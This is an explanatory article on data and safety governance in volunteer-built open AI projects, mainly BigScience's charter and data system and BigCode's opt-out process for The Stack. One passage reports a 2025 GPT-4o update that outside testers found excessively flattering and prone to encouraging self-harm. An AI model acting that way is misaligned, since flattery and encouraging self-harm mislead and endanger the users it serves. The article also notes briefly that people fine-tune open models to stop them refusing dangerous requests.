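# Safety norms in volunteer-built open AI model projects

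## What are volunteer-built open model projects?

A volunteer-built open model project makes an AI model, or a dataset for training one, and lets outsiders take part. Unpaid contributors do a substantial share of the work. The best-known examples are Masakhane, EleutherAI, BigScience, LAION and BigCode, which all began around 2020 or soon after. All five relied on host organisations, which are companies, institutes and nonprofits that supply a project's computing, staff, legal identity or storage. One host, the AI company Hugging Face, helped pay for or run three of the five. Its website, the Hugging Face Hub, is the main place where developers share models.

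Companies also give models away, but usually only after finishing them. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (Linåker, Osborne and colleagues, 2025), an interview study of 14 projects, describes this as the normal pattern and names EleutherAI and BigScience among the few efforts in which a community took part from the earliest stages. Early participation matters a good deal for safety because it lets people outside the company argue about the data and the rules before either is settled.

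### From corpus to release

A language model is trained on a corpus, a very large collection of text or code, and an image generator on pictures paired with captions. To pre-train a language model, software works through the corpus, predicts the next word of each passage and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, when the prediction is wrong. In practice the weights are the model, because anyone who has the file can run it. Pre-training accounts for most of the cost. SiliconANGLE (2022) reported that BigScience's final run took 117 days on a French supercomputer, under a grant of computing time that the project valued at about €3 million.

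Pre-training produces a base model, which continues text fluently but does not reliably follow instructions. In post-training, developers train it further on sample instructions with good answers and on human judgements about which of two answers is better, and they may add filters against harmful output. They then release the model by uploading it to a public site. Other people fine-tune it (train it a little more for their own language or task), shrink it to run on cheaper hardware, and upload their versions.

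A project can publish any combination of its data, code, weights and documentation. A model has open weights if anyone can download, run and modify it, but outsiders cannot check what it learned from unless the training data is also published. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, therefore reserves the term "open source AI" for systems that come with weights, code and either the training data or a sufficiently detailed account of it. Many developers also use the term for systems that don't meet these requirements.

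The volunteer-built projects have mostly published more than their models' weights, but rarely everything. EleutherAI released its Pythia models with snapshots taken during training and a record of the order of the training data. BigCode published 6.4 terabytes of filtered code but kept the far larger raw collection for the project's stewards. LAION's main dataset contains captions and links to images on the web, but not the images themselves.

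### Why a download differs from a service

A company that offers its model as an online service keeps the weights on its own machines. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which it served this way. Outside testers found the new version excessively flattering and prone to encouraging self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous one. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares that episode with gpt-oss-120b. OpenAI published this model's weights, and it has over three million downloads a month. If it had a similar fault, OpenAI could stop distributing the weights but would have no reliable way to withdraw copies people had already downloaded.

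People who have a copy of a model can also alter it. They can effortlessly remove filters that sit outside the model and screen questions or answers. Fine-tuning can stop the model from refusing dangerous requests, and Casper and colleagues report that people have tuned thousands of text models for this purpose. They argue that enough data and training can defeat any safeguard, so the realistic aim is to make tampering difficult.

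The publisher also cannot watch how people use the model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes some partial substitutes: hidden signals that let an investigator trace a modified model to its source, checks on publicly posted altered versions, and guesses based on the abuse of comparable paid services. These can reveal kinds of misuse, but the publisher still sees less than the operator of an online service would.

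Publishing a model also has a benefit, because researchers with no ties to its developer can then study its inner workings. Casper and colleagues point to the independent safety research that followed the release of DeepSeek's R1. EleutherAI's early members similarly wanted a public equivalent of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, because they did not want the dangers of such systems hidden from the public.

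The harm a model can do once copies are outside its makers' control depends on its capabilities, and the gap between open and closed models has shrunk. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones. Companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and OpenAI make the strong open models, and no volunteer project competes with them. Volunteers have more influence through the data and tools they make for others to build on. For instance, Stability AI trained the image generator Stable Diffusion on a two-billion-image portion of LAION's dataset, according to *LAION Roars*, a history of the project. As with model weights, the makers of a dataset cannot recall it once other people have copied it.

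### Five projects

Masakhane, whose name means roughly "we build together" in isiZulu, is the oldest of the five. Its members build translation systems, speech tools and datasets for African languages, and by February 2020 more than 35 of them had published results for over 38 languages. The only requirement for joining is to follow a code of conduct, and the project counts over 1,000 participants from 30 African countries. A foundation formed around the community now runs the Masakhane African Languages Hub, with funding from Google.org, the Gates Foundation, the British foreign ministry and Canada's International Development Research Centre, according to HapaKenya's *Masakhane Hub launches landmark funding initiative to scale AI* (2026).

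EleutherAI started in July 2020 as a Discord chat server for people who wanted to reproduce GPT-3 in the open. It produced the Pile, an 800-gigabyte corpus, and a series of models leading to GPT-NeoX-20B, for a time the largest open language model. Anyone could join the server and read nearly all of the discussion. In *EleutherAI*, Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022) thank several cloud-computing firms, Google's TPU Research Cloud, Stability AI and the investor Nat Friedman for money or machine time.

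BigScience came out of talks in late 2020 and early 2021 between Hugging Face and the organizations behind Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer. It ran as a research workshop until mid-2022 and produced ROOTS, a 1.6-terabyte corpus, and BLOOM, a model that handles 46 languages. Participants who registered received access to an invitation-only workspace. French research agencies paid for the computing, and Hugging Face supplied staff.

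LAION began in spring 2021, when Christoph Schuhmann, a schoolteacher in Hamburg, wrote some rough code and asked for help with it on Discord. Members ran parts of the data collection on their own computers to produce LAION-5B, a set of 5.85 billion image links with captions. *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) lists Hugging Face and Stability AI as sponsors. A German supercomputing centre provided computing time for the test models. The sums donated were small, with Stability AI's founder giving between $9,000 and $10,000.

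Hugging Face and the software company ServiceNow launched BigCode in September 2022 as a successor to BigScience, to build models that write computer code. The two companies paid for nearly everything. BigCode made a dataset called The Stack and, in May 2023, the StarCoder models, which matched or beat an earlier OpenAI coding model on a range of tests. People applying to join needed a professional research background and time to spare.

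### How much of the work do volunteers do?

BigCode is the only project that has tried to quantify its labour. *The BigCode Project Governance Card* (Hughes, de Vries and colleagues, 2023) counts 675 participants from 62 countries as of May 2023. It estimates that employees of the two host companies contributed the equivalent of six full-time staff for the duration of the project, and that volunteers contributed at least as much.

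So "volunteer-built" is fair, with qualifications. The volunteer half is an estimate, and eight of the card's nine authors worked for the hosts. The volunteer work was also spread thinly, averaging about 25 minutes a week per person if some 600 people together supplied the equivalent of six full-time posts. A few people must have done a great deal while many others followed a chat channel, and the true total may be well above the minimum.

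Participation in BigScience was similarly lopsided. Over 1,200 people registered, but Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues (2022), in *BigScience*, could trace a direct contribution to the published results for only 365 of them. Headcounts in this field also need care because sources can disagree or count different groups. GENCI (2022), the French agency that funds Jean Zay, credited BigScience with 1,200 researchers from 38 countries. Akiki and colleagues counted 38 countries among 308 traced contributors, and the project itself reported more than 70 countries when it announced BLOOM.

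"Unpaid" is also an imprecise term. Most of those who answered BigScience's closing survey said they had joined without being explicitly paid to do so, but only 24 people answered. BigCode generally expected applicants to belong to a university or a company, so some of its volunteers were presumably being paid by an employer while they took part. The project also used paid workers who were not volunteers. Hugging Face spent $39,000 on 1,399 crowd workers in 35 countries, who marked names, passwords and other private information in samples of code.

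The projects ran into the limits of unpaid work. Phang and colleagues describe members who joined with enthusiasm, drifted away and left tasks late or unfinished. EleutherAI became a nonprofit research institute in early 2023 because, according to its retrospective, doing advanced research on the side of a forty-hour job was unsustainable for most contributors. It now has 15 full- and part-time staff and about a dozen regular volunteers. Masakhane's Hub likewise has managers for grants, finance and operations, and LAION has become a registered German association with a core team of 21. For some of these groups, "volunteer-built" describes how they began better than how they work today. This matters for safety because somebody has to answer complaints about a published dataset or model for years.

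### Work, rules and machines

People can have power over a model project by doing the work, setting the rules, or controlling the computers and the download page. Different people can hold each kind of power, so those who do most of the work do not necessarily run the project.

| Project | Who does the work | Who sets the rules | Who supplies computers and hosting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masakhane | Community members; now also Hub staff and grant recipients | Community values and code of conduct; Hub leadership for its grants | Free Google notebooks and GitHub in the early work |
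| EleutherAI | Volunteers at first; now staff and regular volunteers | Members who start a project; since 2023 also three directors and a board | Donated cloud computing; a US government supercomputer |
| BigScience | Mostly unpaid researchers, with Hugging Face staff | About 30 working groups, by consensus | French state (training); Hugging Face (workspace and downloads) |
| LAION | Discord members and a core team | The core team | Stability AI, a German supercomputing centre, members' own machines; hosting from Hugging Face and Stability AI |
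| BigCode | Volunteers and host staff, in perhaps equal parts | Working groups; a steering committee led by the two hosts as last resort | ServiceNow and Hugging Face |

BigCode had the clearest governance rules. Any participant could join any working group, and the steering committee, led by one person from each company, handled only the questions that a group could not settle. But ServiceNow staff had collected the raw code over several months before the project's public launch. By the time volunteers joined to discuss consent, the project had already chosen GitHub as the source and required a permissive licence for inclusion.

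BigScience went further towards self-government. Its members wrote an ethical charter together, and its working groups were supposed to hear every relevant concern before moving on. When seeking consensus conflicted with deadlines, Hugging Face assigned staff to finish the work, and Akiki and colleagues doubt that the project would have accomplished what it did without them. The supercomputer's schedule also affected data governance. Decisions about how to govern data should come before the choice of sources, but the machine was available only at certain times, so the corpus had a fixed deadline and the groups had to do much of both at once.

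LAION's position was weaker still. CTPwiki's *LAION* quotes a member as saying that people the core team had approved could run jobs on idle processors in Stability AI's cluster, and that the company could take the processors back when it wanted them. EleutherAI depended on more donors. Its director, Biderman, told the US Senate that it shared a large grant of time on a government supercomputer with LAION and the Canadian institute Mila. But EleutherAI had no formal membership, so when Connor Leahy and Sid Black stepped down as leaders and Leahy announced that control would pass to trusted friends, there were no members to vote on it.

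Each project must decide whose data to use, which uses of the model to forbid, and what to release. Volunteers choose the data before pre-training, and the choice is hard to reverse afterwards; Hughes and colleagues call removing specific information from trained weights an open technical challenge. Projects forbid harmful uses through licence terms, but they will never meet or observe most of the people those terms address. Releasing a model requires the cooperation of the download host, and neither the host nor the volunteers can undo the release once others have copied the file.

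## How did BigScience turn shared values into rules for data?

BigScience set out to decide how to treat other people's text before training a model on it. Its organisers wanted to avoid what Akiki and colleagues call the "train first, ask questions later" approach to AI. Participants wrote a charter of values, designed an international system for looking after language data, and drafted a contract to go with it. They also delivered the 1.6 terabytes of text required in time for their slot on a supercomputer, but ran out of time to build most of the system.

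### How the project made decisions

BigScience began as an application for time on the Jean Zay supercomputer, which had nearly 2,700 graphics processors. The applicants named openness, inclusion and responsibility as the values that would drive the work. They proposed ten working groups, and participants added more until there were 30. Each group had chairs, who kept in touch through regular calls. Anyone could read a group's working documents, but only its members could edit them.

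*The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* (Laurençon, Saulnier et al., 2023) describes how four groups shared the work on the training data. Data Governance set the values and the rules for using and releasing text. Data Sourcing and Preparation collected and cleaned the text, Privacy dealt with personal information, and Legal Scholarship studied the law in the countries involved. Two Hugging Face employees managed the programme, one of them full-time.

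Jernite, Pistilli and Muñoz Ferrandis (2022) explain in *Social Context of LLMs* that the groups' consensus rule did not require unanimity. In a few cases, participants could not settle a matter and asked a core organiser to decide.

Legal questions came up in all the groups. In January 2022, the project took them to about 30 legal scholars, most of them postgraduate law students, at a week-long event with New York University. The scholars produced a playbook for nine jurisdictions that covers copyright, licensing, privacy, research exceptions, and material that is illegal to collect.

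### The ethical charter

Participants drafted the charter over months of biweekly discussions. Few people took part until there was a first draft to argue about. The organisers adopted the latest version through a questionnaire, which left less room for nuance but reached members who had no time for meetings. Specialists in ethics and law made the final revision.

The charter has five core values:

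- inclusivity, meaning a sense of belonging as well as freedom from discrimination;
- diversity of cultures, academic fields and institutions;
- reproducibility, so that other researchers can repeat the work;
- openness about both the process and the results;
- responsibility, individual and collective, for social and environmental effects.

The drafters found Western ethical theories such as utilitarianism a poor fit because they wanted people who defined values differently to be able to work together. They turned to the Confucian idea of harmony, in which conflicting views coexist and participants look for a balance between them. They also separated ends, such as inclusivity, from the means to them, such as working across disciplines. The community could later replace a means without reopening the argument about ends.

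BigScience's charter bound the project's members, individually and as a group. Members had the right to object to its values, and the charter set no penalty for violations. The charter did not bind people who later used the model. For them, the drafters deferred to the licence and the model card, a document published with a model to describe its intended uses, test results and limits.

*Stronger Together* (Pistilli, Jernite and colleagues, 2023) explains how the charter, licence and model card should work together. A charter is difficult to enforce on its own, so its values have to be written into a document that people can enforce, which for BigScience was the RAIL licence. With reproducibility, for example, the charter names it as a value, the licence permits outsiders to study and reuse the model, and the model card lists the hardware they would need to repeat the training. The model card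 also informs the licence, since whoever drafts the list of forbidden uses needs to know what the model can do and where it fails.

This is a sensible division of labour, but there is little evidence for it. All four authors worked at Hugging Face, and their analysis shows how the documents fit together but does not test whether the charter changed anyone's conduct.

### A separate set of values for data

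The charter was too general to settle what the project could do with a particular newspaper or website, so the data governance group wrote its own list of values. *Data Governance in the Age of Large-Scale Data-Driven Language Technology* (Jernite, Rogers and colleagues, 2022) presents the list alongside a proposed system. Under these values, individuals and communities should have meaningful control over whether their language data enters public resources, and people should control who sees their personal information. People should also keep legal control of their work, receive credit for it, and share in the money and other benefits from its use. Local views should take precedence in local decisions.

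The list is demanding, particularly on consent and benefit sharing. It began with three co-leads, who wrote most of the first planning documents with comments from a few others. A group of about ten then marked the values they found in those documents and agreed on definitions, aiming to have a basic set within two months. The group eventually grew to more than 50, but newcomers received the values as part of their introduction to the project. Jernite and colleagues themselves warn that whoever writes standards first tends to protect their own interests.

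Other participants had some effect. People with ties to Africa and South-East Asia pointed out that fully open data can make exploitation easier, and they raised the demand for a fair share of the benefits.

### The proposed system

The designers first looked at how AI researchers stored datasets and found two common arrangements. Central archives keep data stable, but one organisation fully controls it. Public repositories accept uploads from anyone and rely on the uploader to check that sharing is legal, which makes compliance hard to enforce. The designers proposed dividing the work among six kinds of participant instead.

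| Participant | Role | In the example below |
|---|---|---|
| Data rights-holders | Decide whether and how others may use their text | A newspaper, its freelance writers and people named in its articles |
| Data provider | Brings text into the system and sets conditions | The newspaper's archive |
| Data host | Stores text, manages access and handles removals | A university library in the same country |
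| Data modeller | Uses text to train or study models | A research group abroad |
| Data stewardship organisation | Brings everyone together and supplies template contracts and tools | An international body |
| Data helpers | Advise on local law and speak for affected people | A local lawyer and a privacy charity |

Two rules connect them. Each party must pass on the restrictions it received with the data, along with any of its own, and modellers may not give copies to others. This second rule matters because a host that deletes an article achieves little if many copies are already in circulation.

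Hosts should be close to their providers, ideally in the same country. A local host can better judge what a provider intended, and the two are more likely to agree on what counts as a legitimate removal request. The stewardship organisation signs none of the contracts. It offers standard terms to providers who cannot afford a lawyer, and other providers may use their own licence. It also keeps a classification of licences, so a host can combine text from many sources without writing a new contract each time.

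BigScience's *Data Provider-Host Agreement* is a draft contract (version 0.1) between a data provider and the host that receives the data. The provider must confirm that it owns the data or has the right to share it, and must warn the host if it learns of a copyright claim or a breach of privacy law. The host may use the data only for the agreed purpose, and must make "commercially reasonable efforts" to credit the provider and to remove personal information before use. If the host learns of a claim over the data, it must tell the provider and stop using the data until they have resolved it.

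Neither side pays the other, which is hard to reconcile with the value of just rewards. BigScience had little choice because it never became a legal entity and so, as Akiki and colleagues note, could not pay contributors or licensing fees. The governance proposal suggests that a provider could receive something useful in return, such as a cleaned version of its own archive. The standard contract has no clause for this, only a space for special conditions.

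### An invented newspaper archive, from offer to withdrawal

Suppose a regional newspaper, the *Lakeshore Gazette*, has a digital archive of forty years of articles. Its editors would like AI models to handle their language better, but they don't want to give the archive away.

The editors first work out which articles the *Gazette* owns. They leave out those whose copyright belongs to freelance writers, because a provider must guarantee its right to share. They then fill in a form attached to the contract. The form lets the *Gazette* require modellers to release their results openly, put a RAIL licence on their models, or accept a statement of values. The distribution options range from keeping the text with the host to publishing it under a Creative Commons licence. The editors tick the RAIL condition and allow sharing only with users who sign a promise not to pass the text on.

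A university library agrees to be the host, though it could have declined. Its staff copy the files and remove what personal information they can find. They are allowed to publish a summary of the collection because the restrictions on distribution do not cover descriptions of the data.

A research group abroad then asks for the archive to train a translation model. It signs a second contract, with the library, which repeats the *Gazette*'s conditions and forbids further copying. The contract can also require the group to download a new version after a fixed period. Later, a woman asks the library to delete a 1998 court report that names her. The library considers her request under national law and deletes the article, which is then removed from the research group's copy at the next update.

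Eventually the *Gazette* gets a new owner, who wants to end the contract. The owner must give reasons and 60 days' notice, and must offer to negotiate new terms with the library. If they cannot agree, the contract ends. The library then has 14 days to stop using the archive, after which it must delete the original files and the cleaned version. The library's contract with the research group should require the group to give up its copy as well.

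The translation model stays in use because the contract exempts any "Derived Work" already completed, which it defines as any artifact made with the data. The *Gazette* can therefore keep its articles out of future training, but it cannot remove them from a model already trained on them.

The contract would need more work before a newspaper could rely on it. It grants an "irrevocable" and "perpetual" licence, but lets either party terminate. It refers to a clause 4(j) and a section on governing law, but contains neither. Disputes go first to a process run by the BigScience community, which ended its organised work in May 2022.

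### How participants assembled ROOTS

The finished corpus consists of 498 datasets covering 46 human languages and 13 programming languages. Laurençon and colleagues report that 62% of its bytes came from sources that participants had selected and documented. The remaining 38% came from OSCAR, a ready-made collection of web text.

For the selected part of the corpus, volunteers began by cataloguing possible sources before collecting them, while other groups planned how to host and process the material, according to *Documenting Geographically and Contextually Diverse Data Sources* (2022). The project held events where people from outside BigScience could add entries, several of them with communities such as Masakhane and Machine Learning Tokyo. The catalogue reached 252 sources. *BLOOM* (2022), the paper on the finished model, reports that any three people fluent in a language could add that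 language to the corpus if they committed to choosing its sources and guiding the processing.

ROOTS was closer to ordinary web scraping than the 62% figure suggests. Participants nominated websites as well as datasets, and engineers took the pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They started with 614 web domains and extracted text from 539. After cleaning, this text came to about 39 gigabytes, or roughly 2% of the corpus. Some of the datasets participants chose were also web crawls, including WuDao, which supplied a significant part of the Chinese text.

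Another 11% or so of ROOTS was computer code. Because of a bug, the software kept only code under the GPL, a family of licences that require people who distribute modified versions to share them on the same terms.

Letting volunteers choose languages increased the number of languages in ROOTS much more than it changed their shares of the data. English accounts for 30% of the corpus, Simplified Chinese for 16%, French for 13% and Spanish for 11%. On the advice of language communities, the project expanded its original choice of Swahili to the wider Niger-Congo family. Of the 46 languages finally included, 22 came from sub-Saharan Africa, but these supplied only about 0.4 gigabytes, less than 0.03% of the total. The project relied on text that already existed in digital form, which Laurençon and colleagues acknowledge favours privileged groups and varieties of language.

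The project used OSCAR for two reasons. Earlier large models had relied heavily on web crawls, so leaving crawled text out would have made comparisons difficult. The selected sources also provided about a third less text than the project needed to make the best use of its computing time. Laurençon and colleagues describe the use of OSCAR as in tension with consent and privacy, because it is nearly impossible to identify everyone who wrote a crawled page and ask for their consent.

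### Filtering and personal information

Participants filtered OSCAR to keep text "written by humans for humans". Software scored each page on features such as repetition, unusual symbols and the share of common grammatical words, which tends to be low on pages written to attract search engines. Native speakers set the cutoffs for each of the 13 languages taken from OSCAR, using a tool that showed them what each filter would remove. The filters discarded 5% of the Basque documents, 17% of the English and 49% of the Bengali.

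Another filter targeted pornographic spam. Contributors compiled a word list for each language and were told to include only words always used in a sexual sense. They left out insults and all words for race or sexual orientation. *BLOOM* reports that a block list aimed at pornography had also removed LGBTQ+ text and African American English from an earlier corpus. The BigScience filter was much narrower and removed about 1% of documents in each language.

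None of these filters screened for hateful or dangerous text. BigScience wanted people to judge content when they chose the sources, because people can be held accountable for their choices. That reasoning applies to the catalogue but not to OSCAR, whose sources nobody had chosen individually.

BigScience gave personal information less attention than its data values called for. The project searched OSCAR for patterns typical of email addresses, phone and card numbers, social media handles and internet addresses, and replaced the matches. It did not search for names or home addresses. It also did not apply these rules to the other 62% of the data, because it considered OSCAR, the general web crawl, the greatest privacy risk. The rules therefore did not cover pages from the nominated websites, even though these came from the same web archive as OSCAR.

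*Social Context of LLMs* (Jernite, Pai and colleagues, 2022) describes a lively argument about what to redact. A crude rule for finding identity numbers also deletes harmless dates and quantities, which a model needs to see to learn how people write them. The dispute tested the project's commitment to consensus before the groups settled on a final set of patterns.

A better tool used language models to find names in more than 100 languages, then translated each sentence and checked whether the same names appeared in the translation. The project decided against using it on ROOTS because the corpus was too large, nobody could fully assess what it would do to the text, and the computing slot was approaching. In a related effort, 55 volunteers spent two months creating and labelling examples of personal information in nine languages. Their work came too late for ROOTS but could help later projects.

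### Who could see the corpus

BigScience decided separately for each of the 498 components of ROOTS whether it could distribute them, based on the licence, the privacy risk and any agreement with the original custodian. It concluded that it could distribute 223. Anyone who wanted these first had to commit to the ethical charter, which had been written for members. However, a promise to uphold "inclusivity" gives a downloader little idea of what they may not do. Researchers who needed the other components could apply through a form.

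In February 2023, about seven months after BLOOM's release, participants added a search engine for the whole corpus. Piktus, Akiki and colleagues (2023) present it in *The ROOTS Search Tool* as a continuation of the governance work. It finds exact and approximate matches, so writers can check whether BLOOM learned from their text. An early draft of the data values included this goal, that people should be able to find out fairly easily that they are in the data.

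### Which parts of the design worked

| Design | What happened |
|---|---|
| Providers agree before anyone uses their data | The project asked some providers, including *Le Monde*, but could not ask the writers of crawled pages |
| Hosts near the providers, around the world | Participants gathered the data on Hugging Face's website |
| An international stewardship organisation | The project did not fully establish it |
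| Separate conditions for each source | Participants kept sources apart until late in processing and released them selectively |
| Removal on request | Records linked documents to their sources, but the network of hosts that was to handle requests did not exist |

The data rules that took effect were the ones a few people could carry out inside the project. Keeping sources separate was probably the most valuable. Most large corpora mix their sources early on, and afterwards nobody can tell where a passage came from or what conditions apply to it. Because BigScience kept track of this, it could release some components and hold back others.

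The parts of the plan that needed outside institutions were mostly not carried out. On an early planning page, BigScience asked hosts to serve data for at least a year and reported approaching possible partners in the United States, Japan, Kenya, France and Vietnam. It also listed two unsolved problems, how to manage access and how people could ask for removal. With no network of hosts, the data went to Hugging Face. The governance proposal had used that company's dataset repository as an example of self-policing, a model it described as inadequate. Restricted access made ROOTS safer than an ordinary upload, but a single company, based far from most of the language communities, now held data that regional institutions were supposed to hold.

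The timetable explains much of this. BLOOM came out in early July 2022 after 117 days of training, so the run must have begun by mid-March. The governance proposal appeared at a conference in late June. That same week, Jernite and colleagues wrote in their data post that they were still building the organisation that would govern the data. Because the supercomputer's schedule was fixed, the model had trained on nearly all the text before that organisation was in place.

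A legal entity could have raised money, hired staff and signed contracts, but the organisers decided that setting one up would take too long. They also thought an informal project was easier to join, especially for people in industry, who might otherwise have needed formal approval from their managers. This was a reasonable way to recruit volunteers, but it left BigScience poorly suited to running a data archive. The draft contract requires a data host to be a legal entity, so BigScience could not have signed it as a host.

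The evidence on unequal influence comes from participants, many of whom worked for Hugging Face, the company that stepped in when consensus was too slow. The few people who answered the closing survey were happy with the project overall, but some disliked the dominance of English, and latecomers had trouble finding their way around so many groups and channels. Respondents asked for more steering and a chance to join earlier. Their answers cannot show how the other thousand or more participants felt, and those who had drifted away were probably the least likely to reply. Joining early clearly mattered, though, because the governance group settled on its values so soon.

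### After the workshop

BigScience held its last workshop on 27 May 2022. Some groups carried on to finish papers or start new projects, but the organised work ended then. The stewardship organisation does not appear to have been formed afterwards. The material that needed no institution to support it survived: the charter, the draft contract, the legal playbook, the data-cleaning software and the search tool.

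The workshop also had several offshoots. One group went on to a European Commission-funded project on speech and text. BigLAM, a joint initiative with Hugging Face, creates open resources with libraries, archives and museums, the kind of institutions the governance group had hoped to recruit as hosts. BigCode, the largest successor, kept the working groups and the company hosting.

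## Can developers take their code out of a training set?

BigScience never built its planned system for handling removal requests, but BigCode built one for programmers whose code went into its training set, The Stack. Developers can have their repositories (folders that each hold one software project) left out of later versions. A request does not affect copies in other people's accounts, older versions people have already downloaded, or models already trained on the code. Developers have also had to wait for removals because the original version of The Stack went more than three years without an update.

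### Who ran BigCode

The project began with a conversation in Utrecht between Harm de Vries of ServiceNow and Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face. Their companies signed a research agreement that set the project's scope, from filtering code by licence to training a model that could match Codex, OpenAI's coding model. They then invited other researchers to join.

Participants could join the open working groups or start a new one with the steering committee's approval. Disagreements within a group went first to its lead, then to the committee if the lead could not settle them. De Vries and Leandro von Werra of Hugging Face led the committee, and all six people in their original core team came from the two host companies, so the hosts had the final say. A working group on law, ethics and governance dealt with consent.

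### How code got into The Stack

To collect the code, ServiceNow staff took the names of 221 million repositories from a public record of activity on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share their work. They managed to download 137 million of the repositories between November 2021 and June 2022.

Software then looked for a licence in each repository. *The Stack* (Kocetkov, Li and colleagues, 2022) reports that it found none in over 80% of them, and BigCode left those out. The project kept code under permissive licences such as MIT and Apache, which allow almost any reuse with few conditions. It excluded code under copyleft licences such as the GPL, whose supporters had argued that models trained on such code could violate its terms. This filter cut the code in 30 common programming languages from 29 terabytes to about three. BigCode later accepted more licences and languages, which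 more than doubled the dataset.

An open-source licence served as a rough form of consent. Hughes and colleagues reason that people who choose one usually want others to reuse their work. But many developers had chosen theirs before AI models could write useful code, so BigCode added an opt-out. The opt-out was a voluntary commitment by BigCode, separate from any legal right to refuse data mining.

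The Stack v2 undermined that reasoning. Lozhkov, Li and colleagues explain in *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) that the dataset also includes files for which the software found no licence. Without a licence, other people generally have no permission to reuse code. BigCode continued to exclude copyleft code, partly because it was unsure how that community felt about AI training. As a result, the dataset included code from programmers who had given no permission, even though it excluded code from those who had allowed reuse on conditions. A developer who found their unlicensed code absent in 2022 would have had to check again in 2024.

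The owner of one unlicensed project demanded its removal in *Legal issue(s)*, a complaint on the dataset's page. Hugging Face's team replied with a link to the opt-out form.

### From search to removal

An opt-out has five steps:

1. The developer enters a GitHub username in a web tool, BigCode's *Am I in The Stack?*, and picks a version of the dataset. The tool lists the repositories it finds under that name.
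2. A link opens a request on GitHub with those repositories already filled in. The developer can shorten the list or write "all", and can include other contributions, such as discussions of bugs.
3. Software checks that the account making the request owns the repositories.
4. BigCode leaves the repositories out of the next version. It also keeps a record of the request so that the code stays out of later ones.
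5. People who have downloaded The Stack replace their copy with the newest usable version.

The third step was originally manual. Developers filled in a form, waited for an invitation to a private page and posted a message there to prove who they were. Automating the check reduced the request to two clicks for anyone already logged in.

The fifth step depends on trust, because BigCode cannot check whether downloaders delete the old version of the dataset. The terms of use in its *Dataset Card for The Stack* require downloaders to update their copies and to impose the same terms on anyone they share the data with. Downloaders give an email address, and BigCode promises to tell them when the usable version changes.

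### One repository and its copy

In a hypothetical example, Ana publishes a tide calculator on GitHub under the MIT licence. Ben uploads the same files to his own account, as the licence allows. BigCode collects both repositories.

Ana finds her repository with the search tool and opts out, and the next version of The Stack omits it. But her code can remain in the dataset through Ben's repository, because BigCode includes a file if at least one repository containing it has a permissive licence, and Ben's does. Ana can't opt out for Ben, since her username doesn't match his. She can ask him to do it, or email BigCode and hope for an exception. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge this problem and say that more work is needed to make consent practical for large training sets.

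It would be worse if Ana had never licensed her code and Ben had wrongly added a licence to his copy. The first version of The Stack would then exclude her repository but include his, and a search for her username would return "No, your code is not in The Stack."

Contributors to shared projects may also lack the authority to withdraw their code. NixOS is a version of the Linux operating system with many contributors, whose code sits in repositories owned by an organisation. In *Opt out of HuggingFace's "The Stack"*, a forum thread from July 2026, a contributor wanted to withdraw but could not file a request on the organisation's behalf. Other contributors were happy for AI companies to train on the code, one of them because it would make models better at working with NixOS. A member offered to put the question to the project's steering committee. The ownership check sensibly protects against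 strangers deleting each other's work, but it gives the decision to whoever controls the account rather than to the people who wrote the code.

### What the early numbers show

Few people opted out at first. According to *SantaCoder* (2023), the paper on BigCode's first model, nine people had opted out by the end of October 2022. They listed 299 repositories, of which 161 were already missing from The Stack because they lacked a permissive licence. BigCode removed the other 138. *StarCoder* (Li, Ben Allal and colleagues, 2023) reports that 44 people had opted out when BigCode prepared the data for its larger StarCoder model a few months later. By 3 May 2023, The Stack had been downloaded 50,200 times.

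BigCode also sought developers' views through interviews and workshops with 50 people, mostly in North America and Europe, including staff of the Alan Turing Institute and visitors to a Mozilla festival. Most were neutral or positive about AI models learning from their permissively licensed code. Everyone liked the search tool, and no interviewee wanted to opt out.

People who did opt out gave their reasons on a form. Li (2023), in slides from a talk about the project, lists several of the answers:

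- BigCode should have used an opt-in.
- It was unfair to use the code without paying for it.
- The code contained personal information.
- The code was too poor to learn from.
- Someone might trace a model's output back to the author and hold them liable for its faults.

The count of 44 shows that the process worked for some people and that there was no mass withdrawal in the first few months. It is weak evidence of how many developers approved, because those who made no request were not necessarily glad to take part. BigCode announced the tool on Twitter, and a programmer who missed the announcement had no particular reason to look for it. Others may have known about the tool and not cared, or assumed that a request would achieve nothing once the data was public.

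The interviews are better evidence of attitudes because the participants had at least heard of the dataset. But people who attend the project's own workshops on data rights are not typical GitHub users. The download figure can't make up for this, because one person or program can download the same dataset many times. It does show how widely copies had spread by the time developers began asking for removals.

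Far more requests came later. In *Opt-out form*, a discussion on The Stack's page, a commenter counted over 1,700 on GitHub. The earlier figure of 44 counted people rather than requests, so the two are not strictly comparable, but demand clearly exceeded 44.

In the same discussion, one participant defended The Stack as a practical middle ground, much better than companies scraping GitHub in secret and offering no way to opt out. A critic replied that this was a false choice because BigCode could have asked for permission. The critic is right that an opt-out is not consent in the ordinary sense, but an opt-in dataset would have been much smaller and probably less useful for building an open alternative to commercial models.

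### Did the updates continue?

BigCode planned to update The Stack every three months. If it could no longer maintain the dataset, it promised to stop distributing it in its existing form and to restrict its use, including for training new language models. The dates in its release notes are well short of the plan:

| Version | Removes requests made before | Time since the previous cutoff |
|---|---|---|
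| v1.1 | 15 November 2022 | – |
| v1.2 | 9 February 2023 | 3 months |
| v1.3 | 29 July 2026 | 41 months |
| v2.0.1 | 20 October 2023 | – |
| v2.1.0 | 9 April 2024 | 6 months |

In July 2026, BigCode's *Datasets* page still listed v1.2 as the latest release of the original dataset. Hugging Face kept offering that version throughout the gap before version 1.3, despite the promise to withdraw a dataset that nobody was maintaining. Version 1.3 removed the code covered by the accumulated requests, along with repositories whose owners had left GitHub. Removing those repositories was useful because people who have deleted their accounts can't pass the ownership check. BigCode's *The Stack v2* page lists the two v2 updates, and there appear to have been none since.

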